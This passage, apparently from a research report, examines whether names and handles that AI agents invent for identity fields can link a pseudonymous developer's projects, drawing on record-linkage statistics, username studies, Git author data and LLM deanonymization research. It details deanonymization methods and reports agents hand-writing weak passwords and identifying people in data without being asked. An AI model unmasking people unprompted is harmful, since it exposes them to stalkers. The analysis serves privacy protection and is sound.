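Even this excess could be due to differences between the prompts. The 30 prompts, each used once, ranged from a request for two names to a request for the opening chapter of a novel. If only some of them tend to make Claude use its default names, the two names will tend to appear together even if using one doesn't make Claude more likely to use the other. Sending one prompt many times would distinguish between the two explanations.

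Gemini used the names Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova together in 37% of its answers about two experts. The paper gives no separate rate for Lena Petrova, so readers can't tell whether the pairing was more common than chance would predict. If Aris Thorne was nearly as common in these answers as in those about one expert, the name would have appeared alongside almost any other. GPT did not regularly pair Elara Voss with another name.

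Pairs of names matter when a form has two identity fields, such as author and reviewer. Someone who finds the same two names in two records may count the matches as two separate coincidences. But if an agent that writes one name is likely to write the other as well, the second match adds less evidence than the first.

### How the context changes the name

In Voss's test, Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen every time, but it never used that name when Brzozowski and Chung asked it for a single expert. The name a model defaults to therefore depends on the request as well as the model.

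Models also choose names related to the subject. Voss got wizards called Wayfarer, Wandermere and Wanderstaff, and a plumber called Frank Dripley. In the pictogram stories, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found 3,487 characters, about 4% of the total, whose name was a word from the prompt. An agent that calls quietphone's maintainer quietphone-dev would be doing much the same.

Unrelated words in the prompt can widen the choice too. Smith put random text before some of his requests and compared the number of different names that came back, over roughly 6,000 trials for each kind of text:

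- Without any added text, the models gave 288 different names.
- With 16 random characters they gave 672, and with 64 random characters 593.
- Four common English words, such as "year fire jacket suppose", worked better than any random characters. The best results came close to 800.

Smith suggests that ordinary words work better than a long string of random characters because the model already has associations with the words, whereas it may learn to ignore the random characters. Some default answers persisted anyway. For example, Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row, even though each request began with a different string of 32 random characters.

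In half of the trials, Smith told the models to imagine all the names in human history and choose evenly among them. This increased variety overall but reduced it for Sonnet 4.5, from 3.9 bits to 3.1, as 48% of the female names it produced were Amara.

Joan's agent would normally have a project's files in its context, and these may act like Smith's random words. The same model might then invent different maintainers for railtimes and quietphone. It might also give two strangers with similar projects the same name. The risk of a shared default is probably highest when the agent's context contains little beyond the form, since the plainest prompts gave some of the most repetitive answers. None of these experiments used project files, so this is a guess.

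### Agents that chose passwords themselves

In all the tests of names, researchers asked a model directly for a name. For passwords, there is also some evidence from agents carrying out tasks. Irregular tested several coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI. All of them can run a command such as `openssl rand`, which produces a properly random string, but they often wrote the password themselves instead.

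Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password itself instead of running a command to generate it, reasoning in one run that such a simple request needed no tools. With Opus 4.6, it usually ran the command when asked "Please generate a password", but wrote the password itself when "generate" was changed to "suggest". Gemini-CLI reacted to the change in the same way.

Agents also wrote passwords themselves when nobody had mentioned one. Some often generated a properly random password when asked to set up a "secure" database server, but sometimes wrote one themselves when asked to set up a server and then configure its main user. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that an agent can operate, wrote its own password while registering an account on the forum Hacker News.

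Irregular gives examples of these behaviours but doesn't report how often they occur. The examples show that agents invent values in real tasks and may do so even when a better method is available. An agent could just as easily run a command to get a random username, and whether it does might depend on the wording of the task.

### Usernames and callsigns

There appears to be no published test of the usernames that models invent, and none of the experiments described here asked for a callsign. The closest data are on login details in generated software. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), from the security company Invicti, describes 20,656 web applications that a researcher there generated with various models. Many contained ready-made accounts with logins such as user@example.com and admin@example.com. Each model repeatedly used its own set of login details and secret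 keys. The key "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%.

These addresses are placeholders, so they would do little to link one developer's projects. They were also sample accounts inside a program, and a model might produce different ones when it signs someone up to a website.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 22,020 handles from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing trailing numbers and endings such as "bot" or "ai", it found that 31.0% of the agents shared a base name with at least two others. The largest group, "coalition_node", had 167 members. The paper treats these groups as a sign that someone created the agents together. That is plausible for a name like coalition_node, but unconnected people or models could easily have arrived separately at "Gpt", the base name of 125 agents. The agents' owners may have chosen many of the handles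 themselves, so the data cannot show what models invent.

Usernames probably repeat less than names on any single site, because most sites reject a username that is already taken, and the agent then has to add a number or try another word. Nothing forces this variation across different sites, so two agents could register the same default handle for different people.

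## When does the same identifier in two places show a common owner?

The same name on two package pages is evidence of a common owner only if one owner would produce the match more often than two strangers would. Statisticians face the same problem in record linkage, which is finding the entries in two files that describe the same person when the files share no identity number. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the standard model.

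### The Fellegi and Sunter model

The model takes two records at a time and compares them field by field. Each possible result of a comparison, such as "the dates of birth agree", has two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance of that result when the records have the same owner.
- *u* is the chance of that result when they have different owners.

Splink is a record-linkage program, and its guide *The Fellegi-Sunter model* illustrates *m* and *u* with dates of birth. Two records of the same person show the same date about 98% of the time and differ otherwise because of errors, so *m* is 0.98. If a group's ages are spread evenly over about 30 years, there are about 10,000 possible dates of birth. Two strangers in that group share one about 0.01% of the time, so *u* is 0.0001.

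The match weight, log₂(*m*/*u*), measures the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the records have the same owner. Agreement on a date of birth adds log₂(0.98/0.0001), or 13.3 bits, while agreement on sex adds at most about one bit, because half of all strangers agree on it too. Disagreement on a date of birth subtracts 5.6 bits, because two records of one person differ 2% of the time and two strangers' records nearly always do.

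If the fields are independent, their weights can be added. Fellegi and Sunter compare the total with two thresholds. They class pairs above the upper threshold as links and pairs below the lower one as non-links, and leave the pairs in between for a person to check. They proved that no other rule with the same rates of false links and missed links leaves fewer pairs undecided.

Their proof doesn't depend on how common true matches are, because it measures false links as a share of the pairs with different owners. But an observer who wants to know whether two particular packages have the same owner has to consider how common true matches are. Suppose a rule wrongly links one in 10,000 pairs of packages with different owners. If the observer compares quietphone with a million other packages, one of which is also Joan's, the rule will produce about 100 false links and at most one true one.

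The calculation therefore starts from the prior odds, which are the odds of a common owner before the observer compares any fields. As Splink writes it, with everything in bits:

log₂(final odds) = log₂(prior odds) + the sum of the match weights.

Odds of *k* to 1 correspond to a probability of *k*/(*k* + 1), so odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 83%.

### The weight of one particular value

A single *u* for a whole field is an average, so it is too low for common values and too high for rare ones. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of a prison population with ten men for every woman. Two unrelated records are far more likely to agree on "male" than on "female", so using the average overstates the evidence from a match on "male". Similarly, a single *u* for all identifiers would overstate the evidence from a match on a common name like Marcus Chen and understate it for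 a rare handle like fencepost.

The ratio can instead be calculated for a specific value. Let *p* be the share of all records that carry the value, and let *c* be the chance that an owner who uses it in one record also uses it in the other.

- If the records have the same owner, the first carries the value with probability *p* and the second repeats it with probability *c*. Both carry it with probability *pc*.
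- If they have different owners, who got their values independently, both carry it with probability *p*².

Dividing the first probability by the second gives *c*/*p*, so the match weight is log₂(*c*/*p*). Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, gives the weight as log(1/*p*), which is the same formula when the owner always repeats the name (*c* = 1). Since *c* can't exceed 1, the weight can't exceed log₂(1/*p*), so a match on a common name is weak evidence even if its owner always repeats it.

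Fellegi and Sunter give a missing name a weight of zero, assuming that names go missing equally often whether or not the records share an owner. Two different names count slightly against a common owner. If owners repeat a rare handle half the time, finding a different handle in the second record halves the odds of a common owner, which is a weight of −1 bit. A second made-up name would therefore protect Joan only a little more than a blank.

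Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested weights for particular values at the US Census Bureau on two files of 20,000 Los Angeles records each. The weights raised the number of pairs classed as matches from 12,455 to 13,136, mainly by adding pairs that had rare first names and surnames but disagreed on some other details. Nobody knew which pairs really matched, so Winkler set the threshold by judgment, aiming to keep false matches below 1%.

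### A worked example

Suppose an observer starts from quietphone and has a list of a million other packages, exactly one of which comes from the same programmer. For any package on the list, the prior odds of a common owner are about one in a million, or −19.9 bits. The table shows how the odds change when the observer finds the same maintainer on both pages. All the values of *p* and *c* are assumptions.

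| Maintainer on both pages | *p* | *c* | Match weight | Final odds of a common owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive handle | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 22.3 bits | 5 to 1 |
| A default name | 5% | 1 | 4.3 bits | 1 to 50,000 |
| The same default name, which the observer takes for a rare one | 1 in a million | 1 | 19.9 bits | 1 to 1 |

Counting packages gives the same answers. One record in ten million has the distinctive handle, so among a million packages, the expected number of strangers' packages with it is 0.1. The programmer's own second package has it with probability 0.5, so the odds that a matching package is the programmer's are 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 to 1. The default name appears on about 50,000 strangers' packages and at most one of the programmer's.

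The third row shows the mistake of an observer who doesn't know about default names. The observer sees an ordinary first name and surname and guesses that one record in a million carries them. On that guess, the match seems just strong enough to cancel the prior odds, so a common owner seems as likely as not. The true odds are 50,000 to 1 against a common owner. One more small coincidence, such as a shared time zone, could persuade the observer to accept a link that is almost certainly false.

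The 5% figure is probably too high for packages overall. Some models gave one name in far more than 5% of their answers when researchers asked for a character or an expert, but many maintainers use other models or write their own names. If the rate were 0.1%, a default name would give at most 10 bits of evidence and odds of 1 to 1,000, still far too little to establish a link.

The result for the distinctive handle is less secure because it depends on *c*, and nobody appears to have measured how often agents repeat an identifier for the same owner. *Linky* (2019), a paper on a tool for displaying matched accounts, cites research in which 59% of human users preferred to keep one username across social networks. An agent without a memory may repeat a handle much less often. If *c* were 0.01, the odds would fall from 5:1 to 1:10.

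A small *p* is also hard to estimate. A handle that turns up once in ten million records could have a true rate more than five times as high, which would bring the odds down to about even. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) notes that such weights help most with rare values, whose frequencies are inherently difficult to estimate. Winkler handled this with a convention: if a name occurred exactly once in each file, he assumed a two-thirds chance that the two records matched. That may be reasonable for two files about the same city, but it would be a bold assumption for two packages out of a million.

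### Names that point to the model and names that point to the owner

A default name is much better evidence of which model filled in the field than of who owns the record. Suppose one model fills in 10% of all maintainer fields and writes "Marcus Chen" in half of them, and nobody else uses the name. The name then appears in 5% of records, as in the table. An observer who sees it can be sure that this model filled in the field, whereas the probability was only 10% before seeing the name.

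Suppose also that Joan's agent runs on this model for both projects and keeps no memory between them. If it wrote Marcus Chen for quietphone, it will write the name again for railtimes half the time, so *c* is 0.5 and the match weight is log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.3 bits. All of this evidence comes from Joan using the same model twice. If the observer already knows that this model filled in both fields, the relevant *p* is the name's share of the model's output, which is also 0.5. The match weight is then log₂(0.5/0.5), or zero.

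This holds for rare names too. An agent that makes up a name afresh each time is no more likely to repeat it for Joan than the same model is to produce it for a stranger in the same situation. A match is evidence of a common owner only when something specific to that owner makes repetition more likely. The agent might have saved the name in its notes, or Joan might have liked it and started to use it herself. Her files might also steer the model towards the same name in both projects, though nobody seems to have tested this.

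If the agent saves a distinctive handle, such as tin-heron-408, and uses it for both projects, the match is strong evidence of a common owner, because a stranger's agent is very unlikely to produce the same string. The handle would be harmless if it appeared on only one page. If the agent had instead saved and reused the default name Marcus Chen, the match would still provide at most 4.3 bits of evidence, though it can mislead an observer who doesn't recognise the name as a default.

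The right value of *p* also depends on the kind of record. In fiction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the name Marcus Chen for software developers. If a model does the same in package metadata, the name will be more common among the maintainers it invents than among its invented names overall, so a match between two maintainer fields will be weaker evidence of a common owner.

### Fields that a model fills together

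Forms often ask for a name and an email address, and an agent that invents both will probably base one on the other. Adding the two match weights would then count the same coincidence twice.

Suppose that 5% of records carry the name Marcus Chen, and that 80% of those also give an address beginning with "marcus.chen". If two strangers' agents both choose the name, their addresses will also match at least 64% of the time, because both agents follow the obvious pattern. If an owner always repeats both values, the address adds only log₂(1/0.8), or 0.3 bits, to the name's 4.3, by the same reasoning that gave *c*/*p*. The total is 4.6 bits. The address appears in 4% of records, so an observer who treated the fields as independent would add 4.6 bits for it and get a total of about 9.

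The error is much worse if the observer also thinks both values are rare. If the observer estimates each at one in a million, together they seem to provide 39.9 bits of evidence, which would turn prior odds of one in a million into odds of a million to 1 in favour of a link, when the true odds are 40,000 to 1 against.

Fellegi warns about the same problem with given names and sex. Two strangers who happen to share a given name will nearly always also share a sex, so the agreement on sex is not a separate coincidence. He suggests that independence might hold if the comparison of given names used one code for any agreement, instead of separate codes for male and female names. With invented values, an observer could go further and give a single weight to everything that one agent probably filled in at once, including a second invented person such as a reviewer.

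Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust against departures from independence" as long as the files held enough identifying information. They were thinking of people's names, addresses and birth dates, where most mistakes in one field have little to do with mistakes in another. There is less reason to expect mistakes to be independent when one model writes every field in a single reply.

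### How unique usernames are

The research on matching usernames concerns names that people chose for themselves. In *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011) studied how likely the same username on two sites is to belong to one person. They collected 3.5 million usernames from Google profiles, 6.5 million from eBay and more than 100,000 from three smaller lists.

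That requires an estimate of *p* for every username, including ones that aren't in the collection, so counting is not enough. Perito and colleagues used a Markov chain, a statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it. After "sara", for instance, the next letter is probably "h". They trained the chain on the ten million Google and eBay names, using sequences of five characters, and multiplied the probabilities of a username's characters to get the probability of the whole name. When they scored a username from the collection, they left it out of the counts.

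A username's surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the username's estimated probability. It is the most information, in bits, that a match on the username could provide. The average was above 35 bits on both Google and eBay. Singling out one person among a billion takes about 30 bits, and at least three quarters of the usernames in every list reached that level.

For a username that appears on two sites, Perito and colleagues give the probability of a common owner as

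1 / ((*W* − 1) × *p* + 1),

where *W* is the number of people who might have chosen it. This is the *c*/*p* calculation with *c* equal to 1 and prior odds of 1 to *W* − 1. They set *W* at 1.93 billion, their estimate of the number of internet users. The username johnsmith has a surprisal of 21.9 bits, so about 500 other people would be expected to choose it, and a match has a probability of only about 0.2%. The first author's own username, daniele.perito, has about 40 bits, which makes a match more than 99% likely to be genuine.

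Such estimates are rough for popular names. A site accepts each username only once, so a list of its users can't show how many people wanted the name johnsmith. The chain has to estimate the name's popularity from parts of other usernames, such as johnsmith82.

Usernames that models invent are a bigger problem. The chain was trained in 2011 on usernames from people, so it estimates how often people combine certain letters, not how often a model does. GPT's default name Elara Voss could easily yield the username elaravoss. The chain would probably rate that username as rare, and anyone who relied on the rating would make the mistake in the third row of the table.

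### Usernames that have been altered

People also change a username slightly when the one they want is taken. Perito and colleagues studied 10,000 pairs of different usernames, each pair listed by one Google user as their own. Turning one into the other took an average of 4.2 single-character edits, compared with 12 for random pairs.

Their main method extends the same ratio by replacing *c* with the probability that a person would change the first username into the second, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the individual edits. It divides this by the probability that a stranger would choose the second username. Two usernames therefore score high if the edits are likely and the text they share is rare. The method linked johnsmith8219 to john.smith8219 but did not link johnsmith to john.smith, although both pairs differ only by an added dot.

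To test it, Perito and colleagues mixed the 10,000 true pairs with 10,000 random ones. For each username, the program found the most similar other username and linked the two if their score passed a threshold. They compared four methods by recall, the share of true pairs found, and precision, the share of links that were correct. The Markov method had the highest precision up to a recall of about 71%, though the paper shows that precision only on a graph. A second method, which compares short fragments and gives more weight to rare ones, did well at higher recall. Two standard measures of spelling similarity also did surprisingly well, probably because longer usernames tend to be rarer.

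The program would be less accurate if it searched the whole internet. In the test, it had to choose among some 40,000 usernames, half of which had a true partner in the set. It linked daniele.perito to d.perito at an estimated probability of only 0.6%, because the threshold that worked best on the training data was 0.056%. The estimate allows for nearly two billion candidates, far more than the test contained, so a low threshold caused few false matches there. The program also failed to link claude.castelluccia to ccastel, which is the name in his email address.

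Perito and colleagues tested their method on people who had published lists of their own accounts, so these people were probably less worried about being traced than most. They could not check the method on dating or medical sites, and they acknowledge that it fails if someone chooses unrelated usernames. Perito told MIT Technology Review (*How Your Username May Betray You*) that about half of users were harder to link because their usernames could belong to several people.

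Matching altered usernames matters for agents because an agent may build a handle from its user's real name, as people often do. Perito and colleagues found that 70% of the usernames in 2.6 million Google profiles contained the owner's first name or surname. If Joan's agent signs quietphone as jpickett-dev, an observer with a list of her other usernames wouldn't need an exact match to find her.

Later studies often use more than the username. *Linky* includes a simple baseline that compares short fragments of usernames, but it also describes methods that use people's posts and contacts. *User Identity Linkage on Social Networks*, a 2024 review, cites methods that match accounts by messages or locations.

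### Shared names in programmers' records

Studies of Git, which programmers use to save changes to their code as "commits", examine fields more like those that agents fill. Git copies the author's name and email address from a settings file on the computer. *ALFAA* (Amreen, Mockus and colleagues, 2019) examined the author names on more than a billion commits and found that many did not identify a particular person. The most frequent of these included "nobody", "root" and "Administrator". Other commits had the author name "Your Name" because someone had not replaced the sample text in a template.

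Identifiers that several developers share cause false links when researchers match author entries to programmers. *A Dataset and an Approach for Identity Resolution* (2020), which covers 38 million author entries, left shared entries for future work. By 2026, they had become the main difficulty. In *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code*, Mockus (2026) processed about 107 million author entries from some six billion commits. The address you@example.com appeared with 69,291 different names in this data.

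The program also links entries indirectly. If one entry shares an address with a second, and the second shares a name with a third, the program treats all three as one person. A few shared values can therefore merge huge numbers of strangers. An earlier version of the map had one "person" with 3.0 million entries, and the first attempt at the new one produced a group of 170,431.

Some of the values responsible looked rare. One was an address from a relay service that hides people's real email addresses. It appeared with 171 different names, or in fewer than two of every million entries, which is close to the rarity that the mistaken observer assumed in the worked example. But among 107 million entries, even a value this rare appears in the records of many unrelated people.

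Mockus first tried to find such values by counting how many different names appeared with each address. This caught 91,432 addresses, but removing them, along with thousands of shared usernames and names, shrank the largest group by only 6.4%. Too many other coincidental matches still linked its members, including common surnames such as Kim, Lee and Smith. Mockus then chose 2,000 entries that connected otherwise separate groups and stopped them from passing links on, which cut the largest group to 7,268. An observer who suspected a default name could run a check similar to Mockus's first one by searching for the name across all packages.

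A trained classifier hadn't been able to break up the group without also losing many true links, partly because it counted one coincidence several times. Two entries that shared the relay address also shared its domain and much of their spelling, and each match raised the score. A classifier could be misled in the same way when an agent also uses an invented name in an email address.

In Mockus's data, rarity was also useful evidence on the whole. For 2.6 million candidate links, GitHub account numbers showed whether both entries belonged to the same account. Mockus scored each link by how rare the shared values were, much like a match weight. With the scores converted to bits, links below about 7 were false 88.7% of the time, and links between about 43 and 72 were false only 0.4% of the time. These candidates mostly came from people who had worked on the same projects, so the prior odds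 of a match were far better than one in a million.

The finished map included 70% of the true matches in a hand-checked set of pairs, and 88% of its links there were correct. Nearly all of this evidence concerns names that people chose or that ordinary software supplied. One exception is "Cursor Agent", the name of a coding agent, which Mockus found among the authors that appear in at least 100 unrelated projects. The name identifies the tool that made the commit but not the person using it.

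## How much does one identifier add to an observer's other clues?

Two package pages usually share more than a maintainer's name. Joan's projects also have release dates, documentation, code and a subject, and an observer may know things about her from elsewhere. How much a matching name adds depends on how much these other clues have already narrowed down who the maintainer could be. Research on records without names shows that weak clues can be enough to identify someone.

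### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the date of each rating. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings, and roughly when the subscriber gave them, could usually find that person's whole record.

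The attack works because each subscriber rates only a tiny fraction of the available films, so two records seldom look alike. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored the similarity between records from 0 to 1. Even when they compared only which films people had rated, most subscribers had no other subscriber's record scoring above 0.5 against their own.

Their program scores every record. It adds points for each film the observer knows about that appears in the record, and more points if the rating and date are close to what the observer knows. Rare films count for more, as rare values do in a match weight. Each film's weight is 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

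Some record always scores highest, even when the target's record is missing, so the program also checks that the best score is well above the second best. If the gap is no more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, it reports no match. The target's record might be missing because Netflix had published less than an eighth of its subscribers' records. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported no match, correctly.

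Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days, singled out 68% of subscribers. For the other 32%, the observer needed only about 3 more bits, down from 19 at the start, which is equivalent to choosing among eight people. Eight ratings singled out 99% of subscribers, even when two of the ratings could be wrong and the dates could be off by up to 14 days.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack on a few dozen people who had posted ratings on the Internet Movie Database. They matched two of these people to Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly all the others, the gap was 2 or less. This small test shows that the attack can work on real people, but it doesn't show how often it would work.

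The same check would stop a careful observer from linking packages by a default name alone, because no package with that name would stand out from the others.

### From film ratings to ordinary writing

The Netflix attack needed structured tables of ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to do something similar with posts and comments. A model first extracts facts about the author, such as a city, a profession or a hobby. A search then ranks candidate profiles by similarity, and a model compares the top ones in detail and picks the most likely match. The last stage estimates how reliable each match is so that the program can drop doubtful ones, as the Netflix attack did using the gap between the best and second-best scores.

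Lermen and colleagues tested this in three settings. The first was to find the real person behind an online profile. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and wrongly named 25. The same approach worked on some genuinely redacted interviews, in which 125 scientists had told Anthropic how they use AI. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names, of which they judged 9 correct. They had no list of the true identities, so the figure of "at least 9 of 125" depends on their judgment.

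In the second setting, the task was to find a known person's Hacker News account from their LinkedIn profile. In the third, it was to link two halves of one Reddit user's history, divided by forum or by date. Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack as a baseline for both.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style baseline at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
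| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

Recall depends on the number of candidates. With 1,000 Hacker News accounts instead of 89,000, recall at 90% precision was 68.3%. The paper's headline claim is recall of up to 68%, compared with nearly zero for the best method without a language model.

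### How the researchers knew the right answers

Measuring how accurately accounts can be linked requires accounts already known to belong to the same person. Lermen and colleagues used Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and had a model remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. For Reddit, they split each account in two, so they knew which halves belonged together.

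Both methods probably make the task easier than it would be with Joan. Someone who links to their own LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than two accounts a person deliberately keeps apart. Lermen and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, their recall may be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in real attacks.

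Even if it does, precision also depends on how often there is anything to find. Every query in the main tests had a true match. An observer who looks at quietphone doesn't know whether its author has published anything else. Let π be the share of queries that have a true match. Of these queries, the program links a share *t* correctly and a share *f* wrongly. Of the queries with no match, it links a share *g* anyway. Then

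precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*f* + (1 − π)*g*).

Using this formula, Lermen and colleagues estimate that on the date-divided Reddit accounts, a simpler version of their attack would still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one query in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is very uncertain, because 90% precision requires *g* to be at most about one in a million, and they had only about 5,000 queries without a match. Even if none of these produced a false link, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would put the precision below 2%.

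The most important detail for invented identifiers is that the researchers deleted social media handles, GitHub handles and the names of GitHub projects, because searching for any of these would lead straight to the owner. They kept employers, interests and the names of colleagues. Their results therefore show how much an observer can do without a shared handle.

### Links that nobody asked for

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave the Netflix task to general-purpose agents, using plain-language instructions instead of a purpose-built program. The agents had to match two ratings, with errors added, to one of 1,000 subscribers. GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the older scoring method, depending on how much date error that method tolerated. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, often because it failed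 to choose between several plausible records.

Their other experiment tested whether agents identify people when nobody has asked them to. In each task, the agent received two tables of ten people, one with identities and one without. Exactly one person appeared in both, and the tables shared five attributes, two of them rare. In one harmless version, the user asked whether customers who review products also spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the person in both tables in 77% of the harmless tasks, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for the overlapping person without naming anyone, Claude 4.5 found the person in 92% of tasks and GPT-5 in 85%.

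An instruction to protect privacy cut the harmless-task rates to 7% or less, though the agents completed the requested analysis somewhat less often. Because the tables were small and guaranteed to overlap, the results can't show how often an agent would link two packages among a million. They do suggest that an observer could unmask Joan without trying to. For example, someone might ask an agent to compare tools for detecting stalking software, and the agent might mention that quietphone's maintainer also seems to write railway software.

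Neither 2026 study tests identifiers that agents invented. Ko and colleagues rejected any scenario in which the two tables shared a direct identifier, such as an email address. They also masked names, email addresses and file paths before analysing real chat logs. Their agent still identified one person from 30 conversations by combining details such as a rough location, a research topic and the dates of events. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people, so the researchers could confirm the name.

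### What one more clue is worth

Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a general limit on how many wrong records can fit a set of clues. If each clue has at most a probability *q* of fitting any particular wrong record, then among *N* records, the expected number of wrong ones that fit all *m* clues is at most *Nq*ᵐ. If *N* is a million and *q* is 0.1, six clues leave at most one wrong record on average, and a seventh lowers that limit to 0.1. A database a thousand times larger would require only three more clues for the same limits.

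Experiments also show that small additional clues matter. In the film forums, at 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, 8.4% of those with two to four films in common, 23.2% with five to nine, and 48.1% with ten or more. People with more films in common have probably also written more, so the extra films may not explain the whole increase. In the Netflix data, knowing the number of films a person had rated to within 50% could more than double the chance of singling them out. Such a vague clue would be nearly useless alone, but it can decide between the last few candidates.

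The same arithmetic applies to a maintainer's name. As in the earlier example, suppose an observer compares quietphone with a million packages, one of which is Joan's. The next table shows the probability that a particular package is hers, first given only the other clues and then given a matching name as well. The common name is a default that appears on one package in 1,000. Her agent always repeats it, so a match multiplies the odds by 1,000. A match on the distinctive handle multiplies the odds by five million, using the earlier example's figures. All these numbers are assumptions, and multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the other clues are independent of the name.

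| Other clues multiply the odds by | No matching name | Matching common name | Matching distinctive handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no other clues) | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A common name makes the most difference when the other evidence is moderate. In the second row, it turns a package that the observer would probably dismiss into a likely match. Without other clues, the link remains very improbable, and when the text already identifies Joan, the name adds almost nothing. A distinctive handle, by contrast, can nearly establish the link by itself.

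### A handle as a search key

The table assumes that the observer is already comparing the two packages. A distinctive handle can also help them find the second one. Suppose Joan's agent signs both projects "tin-heron-408". Someone reading quietphone's page can search for that string, and if a search engine has indexed both pages, the results will include railtimes' page, which shows Joan's legal name. The observer doesn't need a list of candidates or any reason to suspect Joan.

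A search for Marcus Chen would return far too many pages to be useful in this way. The name might still help someone choose between a few programmers they already suspect. An outsider can't search for a username that only a site's operator can see.

Finding the right candidate is difficult for language models. On the Reddit accounts divided by date, the true match was among the 15 most similar profiles for about 80% of queries. For the other 20%, the model that made the final choice never received the right profile. A distinctive handle in both halves would probably have put many of the missing profiles among the 15, but Lermen and colleagues had no reason to test that.

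For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around real people and asked models to identify those people. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the models succeeded more than 88% of the time. Some of this success doesn't come from the search, because models sometimes guessed a name first and searched only to confirm it. Without any search, three open models identified between 15% and 28% of the people.

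When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell by half, but several reasoning models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. The false name Peter Hallam might similarly lead an observer's agent to the wrong person, or the agent might ignore it because all the other clues point to Joan. This is only an analogy, because Wen and Li changed details on purpose and removed all personal names.

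### Whether style links the projects anyway

Joan's writing may identify her whatever her agent puts in the maintainer field, which is one reason to worry less about handles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments from Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. If a model can name Joan from a page of quietphone's documentation, she is in the bottom row of the table, and a matching handle adds almost nothing.

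However, these people write a lot, and Iyyer found that accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages, but could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. A programmer with one railway library and few posts may be much harder to recognise.

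Coding style can also be a clue. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that attributed code correctly about two-thirds of the time among hundreds of programmers, given one sample of each programmer's work. Choosing among hundreds of known programmers is easier than searching a million packages, but the method could be enough for an observer who already has a short list.

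Searching for an exact string is cheaper than any of these methods and takes less skill. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. A company that sells stalking software could easily afford that, so the price protects Joan mainly from the merely curious. Anyone who can use a search engine can look up a handle for free. Models also sometimes refuse to identify people. Their guesses about style are hard for others to check, whereas anyone can see that two pages contain the same string.

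Joan's style may also be less visible if her agent does the writing. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, studied 33,580 proposed code changes from five coding agents and found that descriptions and commit messages revealed which agent had written them, while the code itself helped little. This identifies the tool but not its user. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite code to hide a programmer's style, and found that it was hard to keep the rewritten code working. Neither paper shows how much of Joan's style would survive in projects an agent helped write. If little survives, her subject matter, release times and the names in her identity fields become a larger share of the evidence.

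## What harm follows when an agent fills an identity field?

Most published complaints about agents exposing someone's identity involve real email addresses that software took from the user's account. Nobody appears to have documented a case of a made-up name linking two identities that their owner kept separate. Harm to strangers has been documented for longer, because databases filled in missing values with defaults well before language models did.

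### What a Git commit publishes

Most of the complaints come from programmers, because Git attaches a name and an email address to every commit. Inside Git, a commit to quietphone might look like this:

```text
tree 8f2c61...
parent 41ab07...
author fencepost <fencepost@example.com> 1780000000 +0100
committer fencepost <fencepost@example.com> 1780000000 +0100

Detect two more hidden apps
```

The author wrote the change and the committer saved it, but they are usually the same person. The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, and "+0100" is the time zone. Git doesn't verify the name or email address in its settings.

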